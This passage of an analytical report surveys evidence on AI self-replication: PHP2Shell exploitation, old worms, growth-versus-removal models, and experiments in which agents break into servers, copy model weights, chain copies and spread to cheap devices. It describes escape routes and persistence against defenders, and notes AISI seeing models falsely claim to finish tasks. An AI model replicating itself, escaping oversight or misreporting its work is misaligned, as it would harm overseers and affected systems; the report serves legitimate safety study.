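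The foundation released fixes on October 21. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to October 17 and adds that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. After the fixes, the internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). On October 23, dozens of experts also said they knew of no successful attacks, according to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026). Most of the published attack programs worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

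Later reports conflicted about the scale of the attacks. In late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful exploitation, though not on a large scale, and Whittaker judged on October 30 that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Yet by November 4, the headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the attack as ravaging servers. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the alarm had been an overreaction.

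Defenders deserve credit for having fixes ready before any mass exploitation was reported. But the flaws were hard to exploit, so the low number of successful attacks in the first week doesn't measure how well people patched. The case also gives the other side some support, because AI helped turn bugs that nobody had been able to exploit into working attacks. Defenders heard about it first because the people who did it chose to warn the foundation, which a rogue agent would not have done.

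#### Ordinary security against AI-assisted attacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a broader assessment on 24 November. It had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents but, as Martin reports, it said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. The agents exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. They were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, and learned from their failures immediately. But they also produced a lot of noticeable activity, which made them easy to detect.

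Although the attackers were human, the statement also bears on rogue agents, because an agent that breaks into machines to house its copies has to get past the same defences. If basic precautions stop it, its access depends less on its intelligence than on how many organisations neglect those precautions. Many do, so attacks that good practice would have prevented still succeed.

The NCSC did not expect this situation to last and warned that future tools might be quieter. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers and a co-author of the statement, has said that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One reason is that mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker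 whose agent crashes a server can move on to another one, but a hospital whose defensive agent crashes a server has lost its own.

A week after the November statement, the agency revised its view of the danger. Two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency as calling this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The result weakens any argument that relies on attackers using only familiar weaknesses. But the agency's advice, to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours, was still a faster version of ordinary good practice.

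### Old worms on neglected machines

Far simpler programs have survived for years through neglect. Conficker, a worm that spread between Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. It infected millions of machines. In 2009, a coalition of security companies and internet organisations took over the web addresses from which its copies received instructions, and its makers later abandoned it. Six years after the takeover, nearly a million machines were still infected.

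Mirai has lasted differently, through reinfection and reuse of its code. It appeared in 2016 and spread to cameras, home routers and similar devices whose owners had never changed the factory password. Restarting a device removes the original version, but another infected device can soon reinfect it. Mirai's makers pleaded guilty in 2017, but they had already published the code and other criminals were building on it. In October 2026, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the operators of a Mirai network were among those trying to use the PHP flaws.

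This record supports the sceptics on capability. Neither program could reason, yet both outlasted most of the people who tried to get rid of them, so persistence must depend heavily on whether anyone maintains the host. A more capable program might well be removed sooner from a well-maintained machine than Conficker would be from a neglected one.

But the Conficker worm weakens the sceptics' claim that defenders set the limit. Defenders had a fix before it spread and took control of its command system soon afterwards, yet they could not clear it from every machine. Anyone who expects people to remove a rogue AI has to explain why they would do better against it.

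One explanation is that a large model needs much more from its host than a worm does. An old office computer can carry a worm for years without its owner noticing, but it can't run a one-terabyte model. The servers that can are expensive, and somebody usually checks what they are running. Defenders also had little reason to hurry once they had cut the Conficker worm off from its makers, whereas they would have a strong reason to chase an active rogue agent.

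The other side can reply that an agent might use neglected machines more effectively than a worm does. It could search for them, move on when an owner noticed it, and run only its harness there while sending requests to a model elsewhere. It also wouldn't need instructions from its makers, so taking over a command system would not disable it. Capability would give an agent these advantages, but the simple programs already persisted without them.

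### A model of growth and removal

A small calculation shows how much capability would have to change to reverse the outcome. Let D be the number of days in which a population of copies would double if nobody removed any, and H the number of days in which defenders would halve it if no new copies appeared. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/D − t/H)

As before, the population grows only if copying outpaces removal, which here means D is smaller than H. Each case in the table starts with 1,000 copies.

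| Situation | Doubling time | Halving time | Result | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast removal | 4 days | 3 days | halves every 12 days | 31 |
| Slow removal | 4 days | 6 days | doubles every 12 days | 32,000 |
| Fast removal, faster copying | 2.5 days | 3 days | doubles every 15 days | 16,000 |
| Fast removal, better evasion | 4 days | 5 days | doubles every 20 days | 8,000 |
| Faster copying, faster removal | 2.5 days | 2 days | halves every 10 days | 16 |

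If defenders halve the population every 3 days, a more capable model reverses the outcome by bringing the doubling time below 3 days, or by avoiding removal well enough that halving takes more than 4 days. Smaller improvements in both would also be enough. Near this threshold, a modest gain in capability can turn a shrinking population into a growing one, which supports the fixed-defence claim. In the last row, defenders reverse the result again by cutting the halving time from 3 days to 2.

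Skill can shorten the doubling time only so far. Suppose that each copy can try to start another once every two days, because it needs that long to pay for a server and move its weights. A doubling time of 4 days then means that about 41% of attempts succeed, and about 59% would have to succeed for the population to hold steady against fast removal. Even if every attempt succeeded, the population could not double in less than 2 days, so defenders who halved it faster than that would always win. To double any faster, the copies would need more money or a smaller file, which is why sceptics give both so much attention.

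The supply of machines sets another limit. If copying slows in proportion to the share of suitable machines already in use, a population that would otherwise keep growing levels off at

N = K × (1 − D/H)

where K is the number of suitable machines. With 3,000 machines, a doubling time of 4 days and a halving time of 6, it settles at 1,000 copies. Now imagine a more capable model that doubles in 2 days but needs hardware that only 300 of those sites have. It settles at 200. The more capable model copies itself twice as fast and ends up with a fifth as many copies, although defenders have still not got rid of it.

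An average removal rate can mislead because defenders remove copies much more slowly from neglected machines. If they halve the number of copies every 3 days on most machines but only every 60 days on a neglected few, copies that keep finding neglected machines will double there about every 4.3 days until they run out of room. The total may fall at first and then rise.

Defenders may also have limited staff, in which case they remove a fixed number of copies a day instead of a fixed share. A team that can remove 100 copies a day will lose control of a population that doubles every 4 days once there are more than about 530 copies, or about 240 if the population doubles every 2 days. More capable copies would therefore give defenders less time to respond, unless defenders could automate removal so that its speed didn't depend on team size.

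## Whether newer models are better at copying themselves

How quickly a population of copies can double depends partly on how often copying attempts succeed. If the fixed-defence claim is right, newer models should succeed more often against the same obstacles. Success rates rose steeply between 2023 and 2026, both in tests of single steps and in tests of the whole process. But the researchers told the models to copy themselves, and nobody was defending the machines.

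### Tests of single steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the steps of replication separately in *RepliBench*, a benchmark from April 2025. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, although AISI's text also gives a count of 65 tasks. Its four domains are weights, resources, replication and persistence. The tasks include moving model weights to another server despite security of varying strength, opening a cloud account, passing an identity check, starting a copy that can copy itself, and building a system to control a network of machines.

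AISI scores the tasks by pass@10, the chance that a model completes a task at least once in ten attempts. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent,

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, which is its pass@10 score. A score above 50% therefore shows that a model can do a task, but the model may still fail in more than 90% of attempts. The measure suits an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but it overstates the chance of success for an agent whose first failure would raise an alarm.

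Of the seven models AISI tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. Models were good at tasks with a clearly defined interface, such as renting a machine of the right size or sending cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check. The models also had trouble getting weights past realistic security and setting up agents that would keep running.

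The scores may understate what the models could do, because some of these failures may not reflect a lack of ability. AISI saw models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, refuse to continue once they noticed that the environment was simulated, and skip parts of a task that seemed unethical. Others stopped early despite instructions not to.

AISI concluded that a model that cannot do all of these tasks probably cannot replicate on its own. It did not conclude that a model that can do them all could replicate, because the model might still fail to combine them.

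In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave later results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The best models were still better at getting money and computing power than at starting copies on new machines and keeping access to them. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

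Models' general skill rose over much the same period. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of AISI's software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed over 40%. This fits the argument that skill at replication comes with general skill, although the fact that both rose over two years is weak evidence that one causes the other.

AISI's trend line tracks the best score up to each date, so it can never fall. It shows that the best available model kept improving, but not that each new model beat the one before it.

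In a small benchmark that lists every model's score, newer models did not consistently do better than older ones. Raizada and Chavarria gave eight models five simple tasks each, such as copying their own code to a neighbouring machine, and the models completed 26 of the 40. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each completed two of the five, the same number as the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5 completed all five. The benchmark's main score also rewards speed and low use of resources, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for first place with Gemini 2.5 Flash despite completing three fewer tasks. These results are only weak evidence against a trend, because five tasks are too few to rank models by and the scoring formula treats a refusal like any other failure.

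### The whole process, with access provided

An end-to-end test shows directly whether a model can combine the steps needed to copy itself. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, ran such a test on 32 systems, each a different open-weight model in the same simple harness. They preferred open-weight models because a copy of an agent that uses a company's model would still depend on that company's servers.

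The researchers told each system to replicate itself onto a second machine and gave it the credentials to get in, but did not tell it how to replicate. The second machine was a container, an isolated software environment, on the same physical server. The system had to copy its weights and harness there, work out which software was missing, install it, and start everything up. A trial succeeded if the copy was running and answered a greeting. Each system had ten trials, with a limit of two hours for the larger models and 40 minutes for the smaller ones.

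Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The best were Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 33 billion weights, and a version of Mistral-Large with 123 billion. Each succeeded in seven of its ten trials.

Systems built on more capable models tended to succeed more often. The correlation between a system's success rate and its model's average score on LiveBench, a broad public benchmark, was 0.69, so general capability accounts for about half of the variation between systems. No system whose model scored below 39 succeeded. Pan and colleagues interpret that score as a threshold at which the ability emerges, but the threshold may be less sharp than it looks, because a system that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten trials.

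The study also includes a small comparison of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which Meta released less than five months apart, using versions with about 70 billion weights each. The newer model scored 32% higher on the milestones of the task and needed 18% fewer steps to finish it.

More capable models were also better at recovering from problems. Llama 3.3 overcame about 90% of the obstacles it met. Mistral-Large overcame them about twice as often as Mistral-Nemo, a smaller model that failed all ten trials. The agents of 2023 had been weakest at recovery, which made more difference than any other skill in the chained-steps calculation.

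These results came out a month before RepliBench and seem to contradict it. Uuk and colleagues count them as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously, and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers gave the models. Pan and colleagues supplied the weights, a machine and access to it. In RepliBench, AISI's models had to get weights past security and pass identity checks, and those were among the tasks they failed.

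### Three generations from two companies

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports Palisade's May 2026 experiment, in which agents had to get into the target machine themselves. The team tested three successive releases from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on the same target with the same harness, so the experiment is a fairly direct test of the fixed-defence claim.

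Each run used two containers on a server with suitable chips. An agent in one container received a single instruction to take control of the other and install a working model and harness there. The other container hosted a web application with one weakness, which the agent had to find. No human helped. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered requests.

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, instead of copying themselves. The results therefore show how well each model can install a large model on a machine it has broken into.

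The 95% range in the table gives the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the results, given the number of runs. This range and the rate before it exclude runs in which the model refused the task. The last column counts those runs as failures.

| Model | Released | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Rate without refusals | 95% range | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
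| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 2–18% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 8–31% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 65–90% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 20–50% | 15% |

Anthropic's models went from 6% to 81% in nine months, and OpenAI's from 0% to 33% in seven. The ranges for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 overlap a lot, so the difference between 6% and 16% could be chance. The jumps to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are much too large to be chance.

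Air and colleagues also recorded how far each run got. The next table shows the share of runs that reached each stage, again excluding refusals.

| Model | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | Started the model | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
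| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% |

Even the oldest models took control of the target almost every time, so the test could not show whether newer models are better at breaking in. All of the improvement came afterwards, in moving a large file and getting complicated software to run. These are ordinary system administration tasks, which developers train their models to do for paying customers. The improvement on them is some of the best evidence for the argument that general skill carries over to replication.

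The figures also show how a gain at one step can look like a leap in overall ability. Opus 4.5 started the model in 26 runs but got an answer from it in only six. If it had been as reliable at this last step as Opus 4.6, which got an answer in 29 of 34 cases, about 60% of its runs would have succeeded instead of 16%. About two-thirds of the rise between the two models therefore came from this one step, as expected from the chained-steps calculation, and the 16% figure alone would have given little warning of it.

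A newer release may still be worse at a particular step. GPT-5.1 copied the weights in 26% of its runs, compared with 43% for GPT-5, though neither model ever produced a working copy.

### A smaller model that did better than a larger one

Air and colleagues also tested four of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. These agents did copy their own weights. The table gives their results on the same target.

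| Model | Weights | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Rate without refusals | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35 billion | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35 billion | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The best comparison is between the two models with 35 billion weights, which used the same harness. The newer one took control of the target in 81% of its runs and the older one in 36%. The evidence that the newer one is better at making working copies is weaker. It had all four successes, but that would happen by chance about 9% of the time if the two models were equally good.

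Qwen3.6-27B did better than Qwen3.5-122B, which is more than four times its size and belongs to the previous generation. It also needed one chip where the larger model needed two. Pan and colleagues had seen something similar. They noted that success rose from 10% to 70% as models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion weights, but their 33-billion model did as well as the largest one. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the smallest model's rate at 30%, which would make the rise with size less steep.)

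It is unclear how much better the 27-billion-parameter model is, because the two models used different harnesses. With both, the agent that broke in had to start a second agent to do the copying. After taking control of the target, the larger model started the second agent in 15 of 30 runs and the smaller one in 27 of 28. Once the second agent was running, the larger model produced a working copy 60% of the time and the smaller one 59%. The smaller model's whole advantage therefore came from the handover, which depends heavily on the harness. It is safer to say that the newer model matched one several times its size than that it was clearly better.

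Even a tie shows that the number of weights is a poor measure of capability. Training methods improve between generations, and some large models use only part of their weights at a time. The larger model uses about 10 billion weights for each piece of text, as the "A10B" in its full name, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, indicates. That is fewer than the 27-billion model uses. The result supports the claim, made in reply to the sceptics' argument about hardware, that a given level of skill becomes easier to move over time.

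Air and colleagues point out that Qwen3.6-27B equalled GPT-5.4 at 33% and that even Qwen3.5-122B beat Opus 4 and GPT-5. But the company models did the whole job as a single agent with a different harness, and all of them were copying Qwen3.5-122B, a much larger file than Qwen3.6-27B. Comparing companies with open developers is therefore rougher than comparing generations of one company's models.

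#### How much the harness contributes

A harness can make up for much of what a model lacks. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an elaborate harness, with tools for making copies, around an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one chip. In 15 seven-day runs on a closed network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines.

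All of those copies sent their requests to shared chips that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the agent also had to install the model, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Before the researchers supplied the copying tools, the agent kept making errors when it tried to install software on new machines.

Most break-in attempts failed, but the copies kept returning to difficult machines until something worked. Because no one was responding to the attacks, this persistence made up for a lack of skill.

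Guan and colleagues used only one model, so their study can't show whether newer models are better at copying themselves. It suggests that a weak result may reflect the harness, the software built around the model, more than the model itself. It also means that a model's replication ability can rise after its release, when someone builds a better harness.

### The chain of three copies

If working copies can't copy themselves, every new copy has to come from the original. Air and colleagues therefore tested in two ways whether copies could repeat the process.

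In one set of runs, the researchers saved the state of a machine after a successful copy and launched the next attack from it, against a machine with a different weakness. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs on the original target, in 10 of 114 runs (9%) from its first copy, and in 6 of 94 runs (6%) from a copy of that copy. If those rates applied to a single unassisted chain, about one launch in 900 would complete all three stages.

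The other demonstration had no saved states. The team rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on one with a single instruction. The agent broke into the next machine, installed its weights and harness there and started the copy, which then did the same to the machine after it. The researchers stopped the experiment after three copies, which took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. The last copy was working and could have continued.

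Each copy took an average of 54 minutes, including the break-in. The demonstration shows that the process can run without human help over the ordinary internet, with a different weakness at each stage, but not how often it would succeed. At the 33% rate the model achieved on the original target, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time.

The copies also formed a chain, each making one more. The researchers had prepared exactly one target machine for each copy, all with suitable chips, and nobody was removing copies.

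In October 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could copy themselves from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

### What the high success rates leave out

Each of Palisade's targets had one easily exploited weakness and none of the protections companies usually add, such as systems that detect intruders or limit repeated requests. Each application also held the login details for the machine it ran on. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real applications rarely hold these, so an intruder would usually need several more steps.

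Extra steps reduce the success rates quickly. If a real target required four more steps, and Opus 4.6 completed each of them 80% of the time, its overall rate would fall from 81% to 33%. If Opus 4 were equally good at the extra steps, its rate would fall from 6% to about 2%. The newer model would still be far ahead, so the order of the models is more likely to hold on harder targets than the percentages are. But if neither model could complete one of the added steps, both rates would be zero.

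The agents also had help finding a target, because the instructions named a machine with chips that could run the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, poorly defended and suitably equipped, but they did not test this. Better models might search more thoroughly, but they cannot increase the number of such servers.

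The company models also had the advantage of working with weights that anyone can download. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent fetched the Qwen weights from a public website instead of copying them from the machine it was on. Anthropic's own weights aren't public, so to copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to get its weights out of Anthropic's systems. Its 81% doesn't measure how likely it is to manage that.

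These rates measure how often models succeed in copying themselves when told to. Finding out whether they would try unprompted needs different experiments. Air and colleagues told the agents to break in, make a copy and not stop until they had finished, and Pan and colleagues also told theirs to replicate. AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously by the time of its 2025 report.

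Leaving refusals out of the success rates makes sense for measuring capability, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have succeeded. But counting them lowers the rates for OpenAI's models, which refused 6%, 33% and 56% of the time in order of release. GPT-5.4's success rate falls from 33% to 15% when refusals are included.

Excluding refusals could also distort the capability estimate. The researchers presented the task in several ways, for example as a security competition or a safety evaluation, and a model may refuse some versions more often than others. The remaining runs are then not a random sample. If the versions that prompt more refusals are also harder to carry out, the published rate is too high.

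Refusals depended heavily on details, at least in Qwen3.5-122B. It refused in 62% of runs on the original target, in none on the next and in 78% at the last stage. Air and colleagues attribute the increase at the last stage to the target's name in the instructions. Refusals this inconsistent would not stop someone determined to make a model replicate, and anyone with the weights can train them away.

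### Constant defences and improving ones

The evidence is now good for the part of the fixed-defence claim that concerns making copies. With the same target and tools, Opus 4.6 succeeded about 14 times as often as Opus 4. OpenAI's models also improved in Palisade's test, and scores on AISI's tests of single steps rose over a longer period. Pan and colleagues found that success rose with general capability across 32 systems built on models from many developers. None of these studies would settle the matter alone, but they used different models and methods, so their errors are unlikely to have a common cause.

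The other half of the claim, that more capable models last longer, has much less support. Nobody in these experiments tried to find or remove a copy, so the researchers could not measure how long one would survive. The nearest evidence is AISI's persistence tasks, on which the best models of 2025 were still weak. In Palisade's test, "constant defences" also meant almost no defences. The older models already broke in nearly every time, which left little room for improvement, so it is unclear whether the newer models would keep their lead against a constant but competent defence.

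Palisade's experiment cannot test the moving-defence claim, because the target Opus 4.6 faced in 2026 was no better protected than the one Opus 4 faced. Each target had a single planted weakness. If the owner had fixed it, the success rate would probably have dropped to about zero for every model in the table, despite nine months of progress in copying files and starting software.

Real networks may well have many weaknesses that owners are slow to fix, as a supporter of the moving-defence claim could argue, but Palisade's test cannot support this because it included no owners. Defenders can also use the skill that improved most, which is installing complicated software on an unfamiliar machine. A model with that skill can help an administrator rebuild a compromised server or install an overdue fix, but Palisade did not test this.

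## Whether small models could spread on cheap devices

Palisade's agents installed models only on machines with chips that could run them, and most such chips are in data centres where somebody pays for their use. A model small enough to run on household electronics would not need those machines. If small models also became skilled enough to replicate, defenders would get much less protection from the trade-off between capability and portability, and they would have no central place to shut the copies off.

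Small open-weight models may have only a few billion weights, while some of the most advanced models may have more than 5 trillion, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). The experts who told Live Science that replication would cause suspicious traffic were thinking of hundreds of gigabytes moving across a monitored company network. A model with 26 billion weights takes up 13 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, a common level of compression, and hardly anyone monitors a home network.

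Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published in October, that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Both researchers work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly but to be hard to shut down. Unlike ordinary malware, it could work out how to use an unfamiliar device. Their evidence comes from three separate experiments, and no single model did everything that replication on cheap devices would require.

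### Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware

Zhou and Freeman tested whether a small model could get a language model running on different kinds of hardware. An agent built on a model with 9 billion weights succeeded on eight of the nine kinds they tried.

The agent installed a different model from its own. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a security company's summary of the study, identifies the agent's model as Qwen3.5-9B and the installed model as Llama3.1-8B. Setting up another model counts as self-replication under the broad definition, but not under the narrow one, which requires a complete copy of the original.

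An agent could eventually get eight out of nine types of device working even if most of its attempts failed. According to Red Code, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded at this kind of set-up about 45% of the time in its early generations. At that rate, an agent has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

The agents improved when they left notes for later copies. Their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The model's weights stayed the same, and the later copies did better because they inherited a record of what earlier ones had learned. This is a simple version of the adaptation in "autonomous replication and adaptation". However, the later generations may not have kept up the 84% rate, and notes about one set of devices may be of little use on another.

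Red Code reports that advice from a much stronger model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, did not measurably improve Qwen3.5-9B's performance. Perhaps the small model mainly lacked facts about the particular devices, which notes could supply but a more capable adviser could not. Or it may not have been capable enough to follow the advice. The first explanation would count against the view that replication depends mostly on general capability, while the second would fit it well.

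### Running a larger model on television boxes

The experiment with television boxes tested the hardware more than the model's skill. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each, or $825 in total. They split a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 across the boxes, because each had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole model. Saxton (2026) reports a speed of 0.39 tokens a second in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*.

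A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so the boxes wrote about 18 words a minute. Writing 3,000 tokens for a task would take 2 hours and 8 minutes, and writing 5,000 would take over three and a half hours. An agent also has to read the results of its commands and write more tokens to correct its mistakes. In a full day, the boxes could write about 34,000 tokens.

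Red Code cites an estimate from Anthropic that the Gemma model would need 71 to 150 hours to prepare devices to run a model. At 0.39 tokens a second, that is enough time to write roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. A person could do the same work much faster, but a copy would not need to be fast if nobody were looking for it.

Dividing a model between devices also makes it fragile. If each box has a 99% chance of being on and connected at a given moment, independently of the others, all 15 are available 86% of the time. If the chance is 95%, that falls to 46%. People turn their televisions off at the wall and restart their routers, so a model spread across homes would need spare devices or a way to move a lost piece elsewhere. Anthropic's boxes were on one network that the researchers controlled.

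A model that fits on one cheap device avoids this problem and runs much faster. After reading the study, Saxton installed a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights on a small home-automation computer. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, 33 times as fast as the television boxes, so it would finish 3,000 tokens in under four minutes.

But the small model was unreliable, passing six of eight simple checks. It was told that it could control only a kitchen light, a hall light and an office heater, but it issued a command to turn on a garage light that did not exist. A version with 4 billion weights might have done better, but it needed about 3.6 gigabytes of memory and the computer had only 3 gigabytes free.

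Saxton concludes that computing power is no longer the main obstacle. The evidence, from one computer and six prompts, supports this for a model with a billion weights, but it is much less true for models that might be able to replicate. The 9-billion-weight model in Anthropic's study would need 4.5 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, more than the entire memory of one of the television boxes.

### Spreading through a network of eight machines

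The third experiment came closest to testing the whole process. The researchers set up eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices and isolated their network with a firewall. They started an agent on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working AI model on each.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Nolan reports that it was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

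To reach all eight machines, the agent had to spread to seven new ones. If it had one independent chance at each, it would need to succeed about 97% of the time per machine to finish 80% of trials. A small model could therefore look almost as good on each step and still fail the whole test. If it succeeded 80% of the time per machine, it would reach all seven in only about a fifth of trials.

Five trials are too few to show how reliable GLM-5.2 is, since four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The result shows that the model can complete the process under these conditions, but comparing it more exactly with other models would take many more trials.

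The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the model controlling the worm in this experiment did not run on the target devices. Whoever ran the server hosting it could have stopped the worm by switching that server off. Zhou and Freeman's claim that there would be no central point to shut off applies to a future replicator that can direct the process with its own small model running on the devices themselves.

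Academic researchers, including Guan and colleagues, had already shown in 2026 that agents can behave like computer worms. Zhou and Freeman cite earlier work in which agents moved model weights between machines in a cluster of data-centre chips. In their own study, they ask whether agents could also do this without such chips.

### How quickly copies could multiply

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap devices to take days to double in number. Red Code's figures make it possible to check this. It gives 28 to 51 hours as Anthropic's estimate of how long Qwen3.5-9B would take to prepare devices. Suppose that every copy keeps trying to set up one more, that each attempt takes T hours whether or not it works, and that a share s of attempts succeed. If nobody removes any copies, the number of hours it takes the population to double is

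D = T × ln 2 / ln(1 + s)

The table gives the results in days, using the success rates from before and after the agents had notes to work from.

| Time for each attempt | 45% succeed | 84% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 2.2 days | 1.3 days |
| 51 hours | 4.0 days | 2.4 days |

These times are consistent with the researchers' estimate, but they are probably too short because they exclude the time needed to find a device and gain access to it.

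These doubling times can go into the earlier model of growth and removal. Suppose defenders halve the number of copies every three days and each attempt takes 51 hours. The copies die out if 45% of attempts succeed but multiply if 84% do, so the notes alone would reverse the outcome. Testing an AI model only once, on its release, could therefore underestimate how well its copies would eventually spread.

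Slow growth gives defenders time, but less than one might expect. A single copy that doubles every three days becomes about 25 copies in two weeks and about a million in two months, if it can find that many suitable devices. During the first two weeks, defenders could easily remove every copy, but they would first have to detect a couple of dozen compromised television boxes among all the world's devices.

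### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman's warning depends on a forecast that models with 30 billion weights or fewer would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They based it on how quickly small open-weight models had improved, and it holds only if small models keep improving "at their historical rate". They added that small replicators able to carry their own weights might be possible soon after.

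Some accounts of the forecast overstate it. Red Code describes it as an estimate of when small models could reach the level needed for reliable self-replication on commercial devices. The original forecast is about when small models could match a model that succeeded in a simplified test, and a small model could do that without replicating reliably on real devices.

The exact date when small models match GLM-5.2 would make little difference to how defenders need to prepare. The researchers published on 12 October, 80 days before the end of the year. If small models closed the remaining gap at half the expected speed, they would match GLM-5.2 in late March 2027. At twice the expected speed, they would match it in November 2026, only four months earlier.

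A greater source of uncertainty is whether the trend measures the abilities that replication requires. Developers often train small models on the kinds of task that appear in benchmarks, and a small model may match a larger one on those tasks but lose track during a job that lasts for days, such as replicating on cheap devices. Even on the eight-machine test, a match would be hard to confirm with five trials, because a model that succeeds only half the time would still succeed in at least four of them about 19% of the time.

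The forecast could be too cautious. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B, which has fewer than 30 billion weights, already copied itself from start to finish in about a third of its runs. It used data-centre chips, and each copy had to reach only one prepared machine, so this was not the same test that small models failed in Anthropic's study. But the result suggests that small models' difficulty in combining steps depends partly on the number of machines and the harness.

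By early December 2026, no one seemed to have published a repeat of the eight-machine test with a newer small model, so the forecast remains open with less than four weeks to run. If a small model passes the test, it will confirm the forecast about skill, but the researchers would still have to show that the same model can run on the cheap devices fast enough to direct its own spread.

### What critics of the study dispute

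Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system project Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, rejected the study's main claim. According to Nolan, Kurtzer said the researchers had set the test up to work and it still "failed to demonstrate the headline". Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers told the agents to spread, used their own testing software to start them, and left the target machines open, so the agents didn't need passwords.

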